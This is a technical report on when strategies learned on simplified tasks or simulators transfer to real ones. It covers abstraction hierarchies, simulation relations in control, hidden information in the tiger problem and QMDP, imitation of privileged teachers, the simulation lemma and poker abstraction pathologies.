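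The extra work caused by dead ends depends on $pB$, the average number of a plan's refinements that lead on to another level. If $B = 10$ and $p = 0.05$, then $pB$ is 0.5, so the search below a dead end soon stops. If $p = 0.5$, a dead end leads the planner through an average of 5 more plans at the next level, 25 at the one below and 125 at the one below that. Search therefore takes little work when $p$ is either 1 or below $1/B$, and the most work somewhere in between, where the extra work grows roughly as $(pB)^n$ with the number of levels $n$. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) found that in this middle range, searching with abstraction is not necessarily faster than searching without it.

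Since $B$ is usually large, very few real hierarchies have a $p$ below $1/B$. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, abstraction made search more efficient only when the planner could refine most of the simplified plans.

The amount of search matters for a planner that can go back and try another plan. A frozen learned strategy gets only one attempt, so the important quantity is $p$. Suppose the designers left out five kinds of detail, and the strategy has an independent 90% chance of still working when each is restored. It would still work with all five restored only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

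Bacchus and Yang also considered cases where $p$ differs between levels. For a given set of probabilities, the planner usually wastes less work if it first restores the details that make the most plans fail, because it then discovers most dead ends before it has built much on them. A designer who trains a system on a simplified task could similarly keep the constraints that most often make strategies fail and leave out the ones that are easy to satisfy later.

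### Plans that survive but become very long

Even when every simplified plan can be turned into a realistic one, the result can be extremely inefficient. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a puzzle that works like a row of $n$ switches arranged in pairs. Every switch is off at the start, and the goal is to turn on the last pair. The switches in the first pair can be flipped at any time. In every later pair, one switch can be flipped only while both switches in the previous pair are on, and the other only while both are off.

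The sensible approach is to start with the switch in the last pair that needs the previous pair off, because the previous pair is already off. The planner then turns the previous pair on, by the same method, and finishes with the remaining switch. If $L_n$ is the length of the plan for $n$ switches, this order gives $L_n = 2 + L_{n-2}$, with $L_2 = 2$, and so a plan of $n$ steps. If the planner starts with the other switch instead, it has to turn the previous pair on and then off again, and has to do the same for every earlier pair. The length becomes

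$$L_n = 2 + 2L_{n-2} = 2^{n/2+1} - 2.$$

With 20 switches, the good order takes 20 steps and the bad one 2,046.

The order depends only on which conditions the planner restores first. Both orders have the downward refinement property, so it doesn't help a designer choose between them, and ALPINE may pick either one. Bäckström and Jonsson also showed that a program similar to ALPINE can't always choose the order that allows the shortest plan without solving an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient general method is known. A standard planner without abstraction solves the puzzle quickly if it gives priority to reusing steps already in the plan.

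They built this puzzle to expose a worst case, so it doesn't indicate how often the problem comes up. Like the bridge example, it shows that a transfer can succeed and still be inefficient. Here the transfer is from simple to hard, whereas the detour was a hard-to-simple transfer.

### When the simplified task allows fewer strategies

The inclusion argument requires that every successful strategy for the target task can run on the simplified one. Restrictions in the simplified task violate this requirement, often by accident. For example, if the detour runs outside the city and the simulator's map stops at the city limits, the detour strategy can't run in the simulator.

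State abstractions violate it too. Suppose the target task has a sign at the turn-off that shows whether the bridge is open. The best strategy takes the bridge when it is open and the detour when it isn't. It always meets the deadline and averages $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 16 = 11.8$ minutes. Suppose a simplified version removes the sign but still closes the bridge 30% of the time. The strategy cannot run there because the system can't tell at the turn-off whether the bridge is open.

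Transfer in the other direction is now guaranteed. A driver who learned without the sign can ignore it on the target task and will get exactly the same results as before. If $\Pi_\phi$ is the set of strategies that can run under the state abstraction $\phi$, the successful ones are

$$S(M') = S(M) \cap \Pi_\phi \subseteq S(M),$$

which is the reverse of the inclusion for dropped constraints. The price is a worse best strategy. Without the sign, the fastest option on average is the detour, at 16 minutes instead of 11.8.

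This reversal depends on the simplified task behaving like the target and changing only what the learner observes. An engineer who builds a separate simulator from the merged states must also choose a weight for each hidden state, and different weights give different tasks. In the bridge example, weights of 0.7 for "open" and 0.3 for "closed" preserve the real chances. A weight of 1 for "open" produces the original simplified task, in which the bridge never closes. That task removes both the sign and the closures, so neither inclusion holds. The strategy that reads the sign cannot run on the simplified task, and the bridge strategy that the simplified task encourages fails on the target.

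Merging states does not always reduce performance. Vereecken and colleagues define a class of tasks in which a fixed plan does as well as any strategy that reacts to the current state. They prove that certain abstractions based on predicted outcomes allow optimal transfer between these tasks. The bridge with the sign is not in this class, because reacting to the sign saves 4.2 minutes on average.

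A strategy developed on a simplified task may come to rely on information that isn't available in the target task, such as the true wind.

### Making the simplified task at least as demanding

Control engineers can guarantee simple-to-hard transfer by making the simplified task at least as demanding as the target. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes the procedure. Engineers replace the real system, which often has infinitely many states, with a finite abstraction. They then compute a controller (a strategy) that meets the requirements on the abstraction, and convert it into one for the real system.

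The conversion works if an alternating simulation relation connects the two systems. Let $R$ be a set of pairs, each of which matches a real state $x$ with an abstract state $y$. Every possible starting state of the real system needs a match, and every pair must satisfy

$$\forall v \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall x' \in F(x,u) \;\; \exists y' \in \hat{F}(y,v): \;\; (x', y') \in R.$$

Here $v$ is an action available in the abstract state, $u$ is an action available in the real one, and $F(x,u)$ and $\hat{F}(y,v)$ are the sets of possible next states. In words, for every abstract action there must be a real action whose possible results all have a match among the abstract action's possible results, so the real system can't do anything that the abstract controller doesn't already handle. Calbert and colleagues credit Alur and colleagues (1998) with proving that this condition is enough to convert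 any abstract controller into a valid real one.

A stricter version, the feedback refinement relation, is easier to check. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017), it requires that every action the abstraction allows also be available in the real system, and that every real transition under that action have a matching abstract one.

The simplified task with the permanently open bridge fails the second condition because nothing in it matches a 35-minute trip. An abstraction in which the bridge route may take either 10 or 35 minutes satisfies both conditions. In that abstraction, only the detour is certain to meet the deadline, and it also meets the deadline on the target task. Similarly, in the air traffic control example, if wind and slow pilots can put each aircraft up to 1 mile from its predicted position, the abstraction has to allow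 for every position within that mile. A plan that keeps two aircraft 5 miles apart in all of these cases has to keep their predicted positions 7 miles apart.

Calbert and colleagues prove that if a method of converting abstract controllers works for all of them, then the corresponding simulation relation must hold. An individual controller can still transfer without that relation, but an engineer would need separate evidence that it does.

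### What the guarantee costs

With alternating simulation alone, the real controller may have to do a lot of computation to find a matching action at every step. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) also gives examples in which a controller that used only the coarse abstract state needs full information about the real state after conversion. The feedback refinement relation avoids both problems by passing the abstract action straight to the real system. But as Calbert and colleagues note, engineers can then only use controllers that apply the same action throughout each region of real states that the abstraction merges.

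The larger drawback is that an abstraction covering everything the real system can do usually also includes things it can't do, and the controller has to prepare for those as well. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) reports that the existing conditions for one common kind of conversion are conservative enough to limit performance. Engineers may even fail to find a controller when a good one exists. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, point out that such a failure doesn't show whether a controller exists for the real system.

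They address this with a pair of abstractions. Any controller for the first converts into one for the real system, and if the second has no controller, neither does the real system. In the bridge example, the task with trips of 10 or 35 minutes is the first abstraction and the task with the permanently open bridge is the second. If the deadline were 8 minutes, no route would meet it even with the bridge open, so the target task would be impossible too.

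The construction by Saoud and colleagues applies only to monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. In some models of road traffic, for instance, more cars entering a road never means fewer cars on it later. The requirements must also fit this ordering, as an upper limit on queues does. Engineers can then make the gap between the two abstractions as small as they want by using a finer grid of states. Constructing a single abstraction that has a controller exactly when the real system does is generally intractable. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute an exact abstraction for a formal language of actions, but only by restricting both the detailed programs and how the abstract actions map onto them.

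Engineers can relax the matching to allow for small errors. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes approximate relations that keep the outputs of the two systems within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. To be sure the real system keeps 5 miles of separation, a designer would require $5 + \varepsilon$ miles in the abstraction.

For systems with chance events, a probabilistic simulation relation gives a bound instead of certainty. According to *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), with such a relation, the success probability calculated on the abstraction is a lower bound for the real system under the converted controller. Dropping a constraint gives an upper bound instead. For example, the bridge strategy scored 100% on the simplified task and 70% on the target.

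All of these guarantees require knowing, or at least bounding, what the real system can do. Someone who leaves bridge closures out of the simplified task because they have never heard of one will leave them out of the abstraction too. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) tries to estimate the bound. It starts with a simple mathematical model $f(x,u)$ of a more detailed simulator and estimates a margin $\gamma(x,u)$ such that, with a stated probability, the simulator's average next state lies within $\gamma$ of the model's prediction. A controller that works for every next state inside the margin then meets the requirements on the simulator's expected trajectory. Individual runs can still fail, just as 30% of the bridge strategy's trips are late even though its average time of 17.5 minutes is within the 20-minute deadline.

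## How hidden information makes transfer one-sided

Revealing hidden information, such as the true wind, is a relaxation, so strategies from the target task still work in the simplified one. A strategy trained with that information loses an input when it moves to the target task, and it may also lack behaviors it needs there. When information is hidden, the best strategy may involve gathering it, settling for a safe option, or leaving a margin for error. These behaviors are wasteful when everything is visible, so a system trained on the simplified task has no reason to learn them and often learns to avoid them.

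### The tiger problem

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The player can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

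At even odds, opening a door is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 - 1 = -7.5$, which is still a loss. The player does better by listening until one side has a clear lead. Hearing the tiger once on the left cancels hearing it once on the right, so only the lead matters. When one side leads by $k$, the chance that the tiger really is there is

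$$P_k = \frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}.$$

Each listen moves the lead towards the correct side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. A player who stops at a lead of $k$ ends with an average lead towards the correct side of $k(2P_k - 1)$, so the average number of listens is $n_k = k(2P_k - 1)/0.7$. The strategy's average total reward is $10P_k - 100(1 - P_k) - n_k$.

| Lead before opening a door | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Average total |
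|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

For a single round without discounting, the best rule is to wait for a lead of three. Kaelbling and colleagues get a lead of two because their game continues after each opening, with the tiger moved to a random door and later rewards discounted, so listening delays the next round. Even without the discount, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step in the repeated game, while waiting for three earns about 0.98. They also found that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the player should wait for a lead of five.

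The single round can be simplified in two ways. In one version, listening is always accurate. In the other, the doors are glass, so the player can see the tiger, but listening is as unreliable as before.

| Strategy | Target task | Listening always right | Glass doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen until one side leads by three | 5.2 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Listen once, then open the door that seems safe | −7.5 | 9 | −7.5 |
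| Open the door where no tiger is visible | −45 (a guess) | −45 (a guess) | 10 |

Each strategy is the best one for one of the three versions. With perfect hearing, the cautious rule listens three times when once would be enough, so it earns 7 instead of 9. The strategy that learned with perfect hearing loses far more on the target task, where it earns −7.5 instead of 5.2. The difference remains even after adjusting for what each task offers over guessing, with the cautious rule losing about 4% of that amount and the perfect-hearing strategy about 25%. The strategy from the glass doors does worst on the target task, because it has never needed to listen and so has no information to act on.

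*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as how much more an information-gathering action is expected to earn than the best alternative. In the single-round target task, listening is worth about 50 more than opening a door at even odds and 1.2 more at a lead of two. At a lead of three it is worth 0.8 less, so the player should open a door instead of listening. With glass doors, listening always lowers the total by 1, so a learner that tries it will correctly conclude that it is useless there.

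The asymmetry depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for the tiger were only 10, the best rule on the target task would be a lead of two, which would earn 6.7. Listening once would earn 6, a loss of only 0.7. With perfect hearing, the lead-of-two rule would earn 8 instead of 9, so hard-to-simple transfer would lose more than simple-to-hard transfer. With the other payoffs unchanged, simple-to-hard transfer has the larger regret only when the penalty is more than about 12.

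### Planning as if uncertainty will vanish

A planner can make the same mistake even when it has a correct model of the target task. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that the state becomes fully visible after one step. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of each state given everything observed so far, which researchers call the belief. Let $Q_{MDP}(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting perfectly with the state in view. QMDP chooses the action with the highest

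$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{MDP}(s,a).$$

QMDP is fast because tasks with a visible state are much easier to solve. But it assigns no value to gathering information, because it assumes the state will be visible on the next step whatever the agent does.

QMDP still listens for the tiger. In the single-round version, it values listening at $-1 + 10 = 9$ because it assumes the tiger will be visible afterwards. It values opening a door at −45 when the odds are even, 6.7 at a lead of two and 9.4 at a lead of three. It therefore listens until one side leads by three, which is the best rule. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, notes that QMDP can choose investigative actions even if they would be pointless with the state in view. In the tiger problem, it chooses listening as a way to wait until the tiger becomes visible.

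Adding an action that does nothing and has no penalty lets the agent wait without listening. QMDP assigns a value of 10 to waiting, 9 to listening, and less than 10 to opening a door unless it is certain where the tiger is. It therefore waits, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again, so it waits forever and earns 0. Listening until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by three, then opening a door, would earn 5.2.

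Hauskrecht proves that the QMDP estimate is at least the true value of the best strategy and at most the estimate that treats the state as visible from the start. A score from a version with more information is therefore an upper limit on what any strategy can achieve on the target task. This limit can be far too high. In the original single round at even odds, the true value is 5.2, while the QMDP estimate is 9 and the visible-state estimate is 10.

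A benchmark called Light Dark has the same structure as the tiger problem with waiting. A robot on a line has to stop at a goal, but it can measure its position accurately only near a light some distance away. According to *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), the best planners go to the light first and then to the goal. QMDP heads straight for the goal however uncertain it is about its position, and then rarely stops.

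*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) compares QMDP with POMCPOW, a planner that keeps track of what it still wouldn't know in the futures it simulates. On Light Dark, QMDP scored −6.4 and POMCPOW scored 56.1. On Sub Hunt, in which one submarine searches for another, QMDP scored 28.0 and POMCPOW scored 69.2.

A planner can also introduce the simplification by accident. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a modified form of POMCP, a widely used planner, converges to the QMDP values when observations are continuous. POMCP simulates many possible futures and groups those that produce the same observation. Two continuous observations are practically never identical, so each group contains a single state, and the planner treats its first observation as if it revealed the full state. POMCPOW avoids this by weighting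 several possible states by how well they fit each observation.

Planners can neglect information even without this fault. POMCP correctly balances looking against acting if it has unlimited time, but *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* points out that in practice it often uses too few simulations to explore looking. Looking delays the reward, and its benefit shows up only if the planner then takes the right sequence of actions. A learner can have the same difficulty on the target task. If it never discovers that looking helps, training on the realistic version gives it no advantage over training on the simplified one.

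One remedy is to reward the system for becoming more certain. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) did this on a two-dimensional version of Light Dark, adding a bonus equal to the drop in the belief's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Its planner scored about 26 with the bonus, compared with about 18 for POMCPOW without it. Two other planners scored between 6 and 21 with the same bonus, so the bonus isn't enough by itself. The bonus also has no effect in a simulator that shows the full state, because there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the designer has to hide the information first.

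### Copying a teacher that sees more

Engineers often know that the finished system won't see everything, and use the fully visible version of the task only to produce a teacher. For instance, a program with a complete map can compute the shortest path through a building, and a robot with a camera can learn to copy the program's moves. This saves the robot much trial and error, but the teacher's actions may depend on things the robot can't see.

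Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what the student learns. Let $f(s)$ be the part of state $s$ that the student observes. If the student can represent any strategy based on its observations, and training finds the one that best predicts the teacher's actions, then

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right].$$

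The student's strategy is the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations the student can't tell apart. A teacher that can see the tiger always opens the safe door at once. Its student sees two closed doors, opens each half the time, and loses 45 on average. More examples won't help, because even perfect imitation gives this result. The student also never learns to listen, because the teacher never listens.

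Averaging can produce behaviour that makes no sense for either the teacher or the student. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, a player starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach a goal at one end, but can see only a short distance. The teacher knows which end has the goal. The student should pick an end, walk there, and turn back if the goal is missing. Imitation instead teaches it to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see 1 step ahead, the sensible strategy averages 19 steps. The imitating student averages 81 steps to see an end and 91 in total.

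In a two-dimensional version of this task, students that copied a teacher with the same range of vision did almost as well as possible. Their performance dropped sharply when the teacher could see even slightly further, but the largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst students.

Imitation also fails to teach hedging. In a task called Poisoned Doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that stays the same in every round. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, gives 2, and the rest give −2. An agent that doesn't know which door gives 2 should learn the code and open the locked door. A teacher that does know never opens the locked door, so a student imitating it picks among the unlocked doors at random. With four doors in all, the student's average reward is $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 = -0.67$.

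Training the student further with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own rewards, often helps. In Poisoned Doors, however, the student would have to unlearn its preference for the unlocked doors and then find the code by luck. In the experiment by Weihs and colleagues, imitation alone scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone 0, and the usual combinations of the two −0.17.

ADVISOR, the method the paper proposes, scored 1. It trains a second copy of the student's decision layer only to imitate the teacher, then checks how closely that copy can reproduce the teacher's choice from what the student sees. The student learns mainly by imitation when the match is good, and mainly from reward when it is poor, because the teacher is then probably using hidden information.

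ADVISOR still needs a reward that the student can find by exploring. Weihs and colleagues tested it mostly on navigation. In a realistic simulator where a robot had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the robot had to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time and reinforcement learning alone 31.6%, although ADVISOR took somewhat more efficient routes.

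Other remedies change the teacher or what the student knows. Weihs and colleagues mention work by Warrington and others that trains the teacher and student together, so that the teacher adapts to what the student can see. This isn't possible with a fixed teacher, such as a shortest-path program. Better sensors or a longer memory also narrow the gap, but only if the missing information is available when the student is used. For example, an air traffic control system can't use its memory to work out an aircraft's weight before the aircraft has done anything that depends on it.

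### Noise and exact timing

Noise is a kind of hidden information, because nobody knows its effect in advance. A learner trained in a simulator without noise can treat the outcome of every action as known, just as glass doors let it treat the tiger's position as known. It then leaves no margin for error on the noisy target task.

Suppose the actual separation between two aircraft can differ from the planned one by up to 2 miles either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. The penalty is 1 for the fuel used by each mile of planned separation above the required 5, and 100 for a loss of separation. A strategy learned without these errors plans for exactly 5 miles. When the errors are present, it falls short half the time, for an average penalty of 50. Planning for 7 miles always gives a penalty of 2, with or without errors. Simple-to-hard transfer therefore gives an average penalty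 48 higher than the best strategy for the new task, and for hard-to-simple transfer the difference is 2.

As in the tiger problem, the asymmetry depends on the penalty, $L$. The strategy without a margin loses $L/2$ on the target task. If $L$ is between 4 and 8, a margin is still worth having on the target task, but using it on the noise-free task loses more than omitting it on the target task. If $L$ is below 4, the best strategy has no margin on either task. Designers of safety-critical systems usually set penalties far above these values, which is one reason to expect the asymmetry in their work.

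Noise-free training also removes the need to react. If a task always starts the same way and every action has a fixed result, a memorised list of timed actions does as well as any strategy that uses observations. A system could learn to turn an aircraft 73 seconds into the exercise without ever checking where the aircraft is. Pepper and colleagues warn about this kind of memorising.

Small errors add up if they aren't corrected. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, the uncorrected position has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ mile. If a strategy fully corrects the last error at every step, the standard deviation stays at about 0.1 miles. Varying the starting position forces a learner to use its observations at least once, but the learner can still follow a fixed plan after that.

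The usual remedy is to add noise during training, but the learner prepares only for the noise it was trained on. If the estimated distance is 5 miles, a system trained with errors of up to 2 miles will plan for 7 and fall short whenever the error reaches 3. Too much noise is also a problem because it teaches the system to leave safety margins that the target task never requires.

### When hidden information matters little

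Some tasks hide a lot of information but give little reward for seeking it. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's comparison on Laser Tag, in which a robot chases an opponent, QMDP scored −10.5 and POMCPOW scored −10.3, so planning to gather information barely helped. The robot receives laser readings at every step whatever it does, so it needs no separate action to observe. They also report that a planner they later found to behave like QMDP had produced remarkably good solutions to a large simulated motorway-driving task, even though the task hid up to 72 quantities describing the other vehicles.

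*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that strategies without memory, which use only the latest observation, can perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks. If the latest observation shows most of what matters, a strategy trained with the full state loses less information when it can no longer see that state. Imitation is also safe where the information hidden from the student rarely changes the teacher's choice. On the basic version of a task in which the student had to find its way past walls, plain imitation scored 0.96 out of 1, and Weihs and colleagues improved on that by only 0.01 with ADVISOR.

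A designer can test for this before training anything large. The designer solves a small version of the target task twice, once with a planner that accounts for uncertainty and once with QMDP, and runs both strategies with the information hidden. A large gap in performance, as on Light Dark, means that training with everything visible will probably leave out something essential. A small gap is weaker evidence, because QMDP can do well for the wrong reason, as it does in the tiger problem, where it chooses to listen only as a way to wait.

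## Why more training on a simplified task can make a strategy worse on the real one

If a simplified task closely matches the real one, a strategy's score can't differ much between them. This limits how badly transfer can go, but it applies equally in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer from simple to hard fails more often than the reverse. That difference depends more on which strategies a learner ends up choosing, and more training on the simplified task can make that choice worse for the real one.

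### How far two scores can drift apart

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved what they called the simulation lemma. It limits how much a fixed strategy's value can differ between two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but slightly different transition probabilities. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately and requires more accuracy as the number of states grows. Later papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), use a simpler form that measures the error of a whole step at once.

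Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total-variation distance between the two tasks' next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. This distance is the share of probability that one task puts on different next states from the other. Suppose a sudden gust moves an aircraft off its expected position on one step in 1,000, and the simulator has no gusts. Then $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the rewards are the same in both tasks and all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the lemma states that

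$$|J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof is short. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel when we subtract one task's value from the other's, which leaves two sources of difference. The tasks may lead to different next states, which changes the average by at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. The same next state may also be worth different amounts in the two tasks, by at most $\Delta$, the largest gap for any state. So

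$$\Delta \le \gamma\,(\varepsilon V_{\max} + \Delta),$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap can reach 9.9% of the maximum value. A discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, so an error of 0.1% per step can add up to about 10%.

The original bound is a little too pessimistic, because it keeps adding new errors even after the two tasks have already gone separate ways. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this. With equal rewards, their bound on the gap, as a share of the maximum value, is

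$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon},$$

which is 9.0% for the same numbers. The correction matters more when the error is larger. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the original formula allows a gap of 198% of the maximum value, which is no limit at all, while the corrected one allows 66%. No better bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of tasks that reaches it. In one task, a state pays 1 on every step forever. In the other, each step also has a chance $\varepsilon$ of falling into a state that never pays anything.

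If a learner finds the best strategy for the wrong model, its regret on the target task is at most twice the bound, or about 18% in the example. The factor of two arises because the model's estimates may be too low for the strategy that is really best and too high for the one the learner picks.

The same argument holds with the two tasks swapped, so a strategy trained on the target task and moved to the simplified one has the same regret bound. The size of the mismatch therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry.

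The lemma also requires the error to be small in every state, whereas engineers usually know only a simulator's average accuracy. Jamieson, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, gives an exact identity that makes the difference clear. In this report's notation it becomes

$$J_{M'}(\pi) - J_M(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \delta(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\delta(s,a)$ is the amount by which the simplified task's wrong transition probabilities raise the average value of the next state, and the average is over runs of $\pi$ on the simplified task. A strategy that never visits the inaccurate states has no gap. If a strategy returns to an inaccurate state on every second step, that state accounts for half of its experience, even if it made up only a thousandth of the data used to check the simulator.

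The right-hand side has the same form as a total reward, with $\delta$ in place of the reward. A learner on the simplified task therefore gains from a favourable error just as it does from doing the job well.

### How learning selects errors

Suppose a simulator gives the correct score to 99% of strategies, and those scores are spread evenly between 0 and 90. The other 1% exploit a bug and score 100 in the simulator but only 20 on the target task. A learner tries strategies at random and keeps the one with the highest simulated score.

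| Strategies tried | Average simulated score of the one kept | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 45 |
| 10 | 84 | 76 |
| 100 | 96 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

The simulator's average error is only 0.8 points throughout. Up to about a dozen tries, more searching improves the real score because the learner mostly finds better strategies that don't use the bug. After that, the learner is increasingly likely to have found the bug. The simulated score keeps rising, so someone who watches only that score has no reason to stop.

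If the learner had tried 1,000 strategies on the target task instead, it would have kept one that scores about 90 on both the target task and the simulator. That strategy is 10 points below the best simulated score, while the strategy chosen in the simulator is 70 points below the best real one. In this example, as is usual, transfer from the simulator to the target task loses much more than transfer the other way.

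But the direction in which transfer is bad depends on the kind of bug. Suppose the odd 1 in 100 strategies scores 100 on the target task and only 20 in the simulator. Training in the simulator then produces a strategy that scores about 90 on both tasks, while training on the target task produces one that fails in the simulator. If the simulator has both kinds of bug in equal numbers, transfer is equally bad in both directions.

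Selection amplifies errors but doesn't by itself favour either direction. It produces the usual asymmetry when the simplified task mostly overrates strategies. Dropping constraints has this effect because it can only make a strategy look better. Leaving out gusts or opponents usually has the same effect. A simulator that leaves out a useful action or sensor reading mostly underrates strategies.

Real learning algorithms make small changes and keep those that raise the score, rather than trying strategies at random. They can therefore find a bug that affects far fewer than 1 in 100 strategies, as long as partly using the bug brings some reward. But a bug that never scores better than honest play does no harm in this example, so the claim in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) that a powerful learner will "inevitably"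 exploit tiny inaccuracies is a bit too strong.

Dann and colleagues are concerned with simulators that engineers fit to recorded data. The standard method makes the average prediction error as small as possible, and they argue that this is the wrong aim because a learner's real performance depends on the errors along the paths it discovers. They propose choosing the simulator $\hat M$ that minimises the largest gap for any strategy:

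$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_{\pi}\, \left|J_M(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi)\right|.$$

A simulator that is good by this measure can be quite unrealistic. Their example is a room with a television showing static. A simulator without the static predicts the picture very badly, but if the static affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to it, every strategy scores the same in the simulator as in the real room.

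The gap is a sum of one-step errors, so a reinforcement learner can search for the strategy with the largest gap by treating those errors as its reward, even when there are too many strategies to check individually. Dann and colleagues prove a formal version of this, using a separate critic to measure the one-step error. They then collect more data where the measured error is large and refit the simulator. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for decisions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and strategies trained entirely in the simulator came close to the best real performance. The method requires more data from the target task, which is hard to get if the strategy that would expose the error is dangerous.

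Another approach is to make sure that the model's errors mostly underrate strategies. Kearns and Singh needed their lemma for an algorithm that plans with a partial model, containing only the states it has visited many times. In this model, moving to any other state leads to a dead end with no reward. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, a strategy can't score higher in the model than in reality, apart from small errors in the estimated probabilities. In the earlier example, strategies that use the bug would score low until the learner had collected enough real data about them.

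This caution can miss the best strategy, which may go through unfamiliar states. Kearns and Singh address this by solving the partial model a second time, with a reward for reaching the dead end. Whenever the cautious plan falls well short of the best achievable total, the second plan has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar state. Their algorithm can explore this way because it learns on the real task, but an air traffic control system with passengers in the air cannot.

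### Poker against a simplified opponent

Poker is a good game for measuring these effects because its rules are completely known. In a small enough version, a computer can calculate exactly how well a perfect opponent would do against a given strategy.

In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is how far below this value a perfect opponent could push its average result.

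*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) examined how programs simplified poker. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about $10^{18}$ states, and the best solvers at the time could handle about $10^{12}$. Programs therefore solved a smaller, abstract game. Card abstraction, a form of state abstraction, merges similar hands, and action abstraction allows only a few bet sizes. The program then plays the abstract game's equilibrium strategy in the full game, where it may not be an equilibrium.

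A game from Waugh and colleagues is small enough that you can follow the whole process by hand. One player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the numbers are the first player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the designer leaves out d. A learner starts by always playing B and shifts towards A for as long as this raises the amount it is guaranteed to win in the abstract game.

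| Chance of playing B | Guaranteed in the abstract game | Guaranteed in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 89% | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 75% | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| 60% | 6.20 | 3.60 |
| 55% | 6.36 | 3.27 |

Early training improves the learner's strategy in both games until it is the best one for the full game. Further training keeps improving it in the abstract game but makes it steadily worse in the full one. The abstract game lacks move d, which punishes A, so the learner keeps moving away from the best strategy for the full game. When the strategy reaches equilibrium in the abstract game, it does worse against a perfect opponent in the full game than it did before any training.

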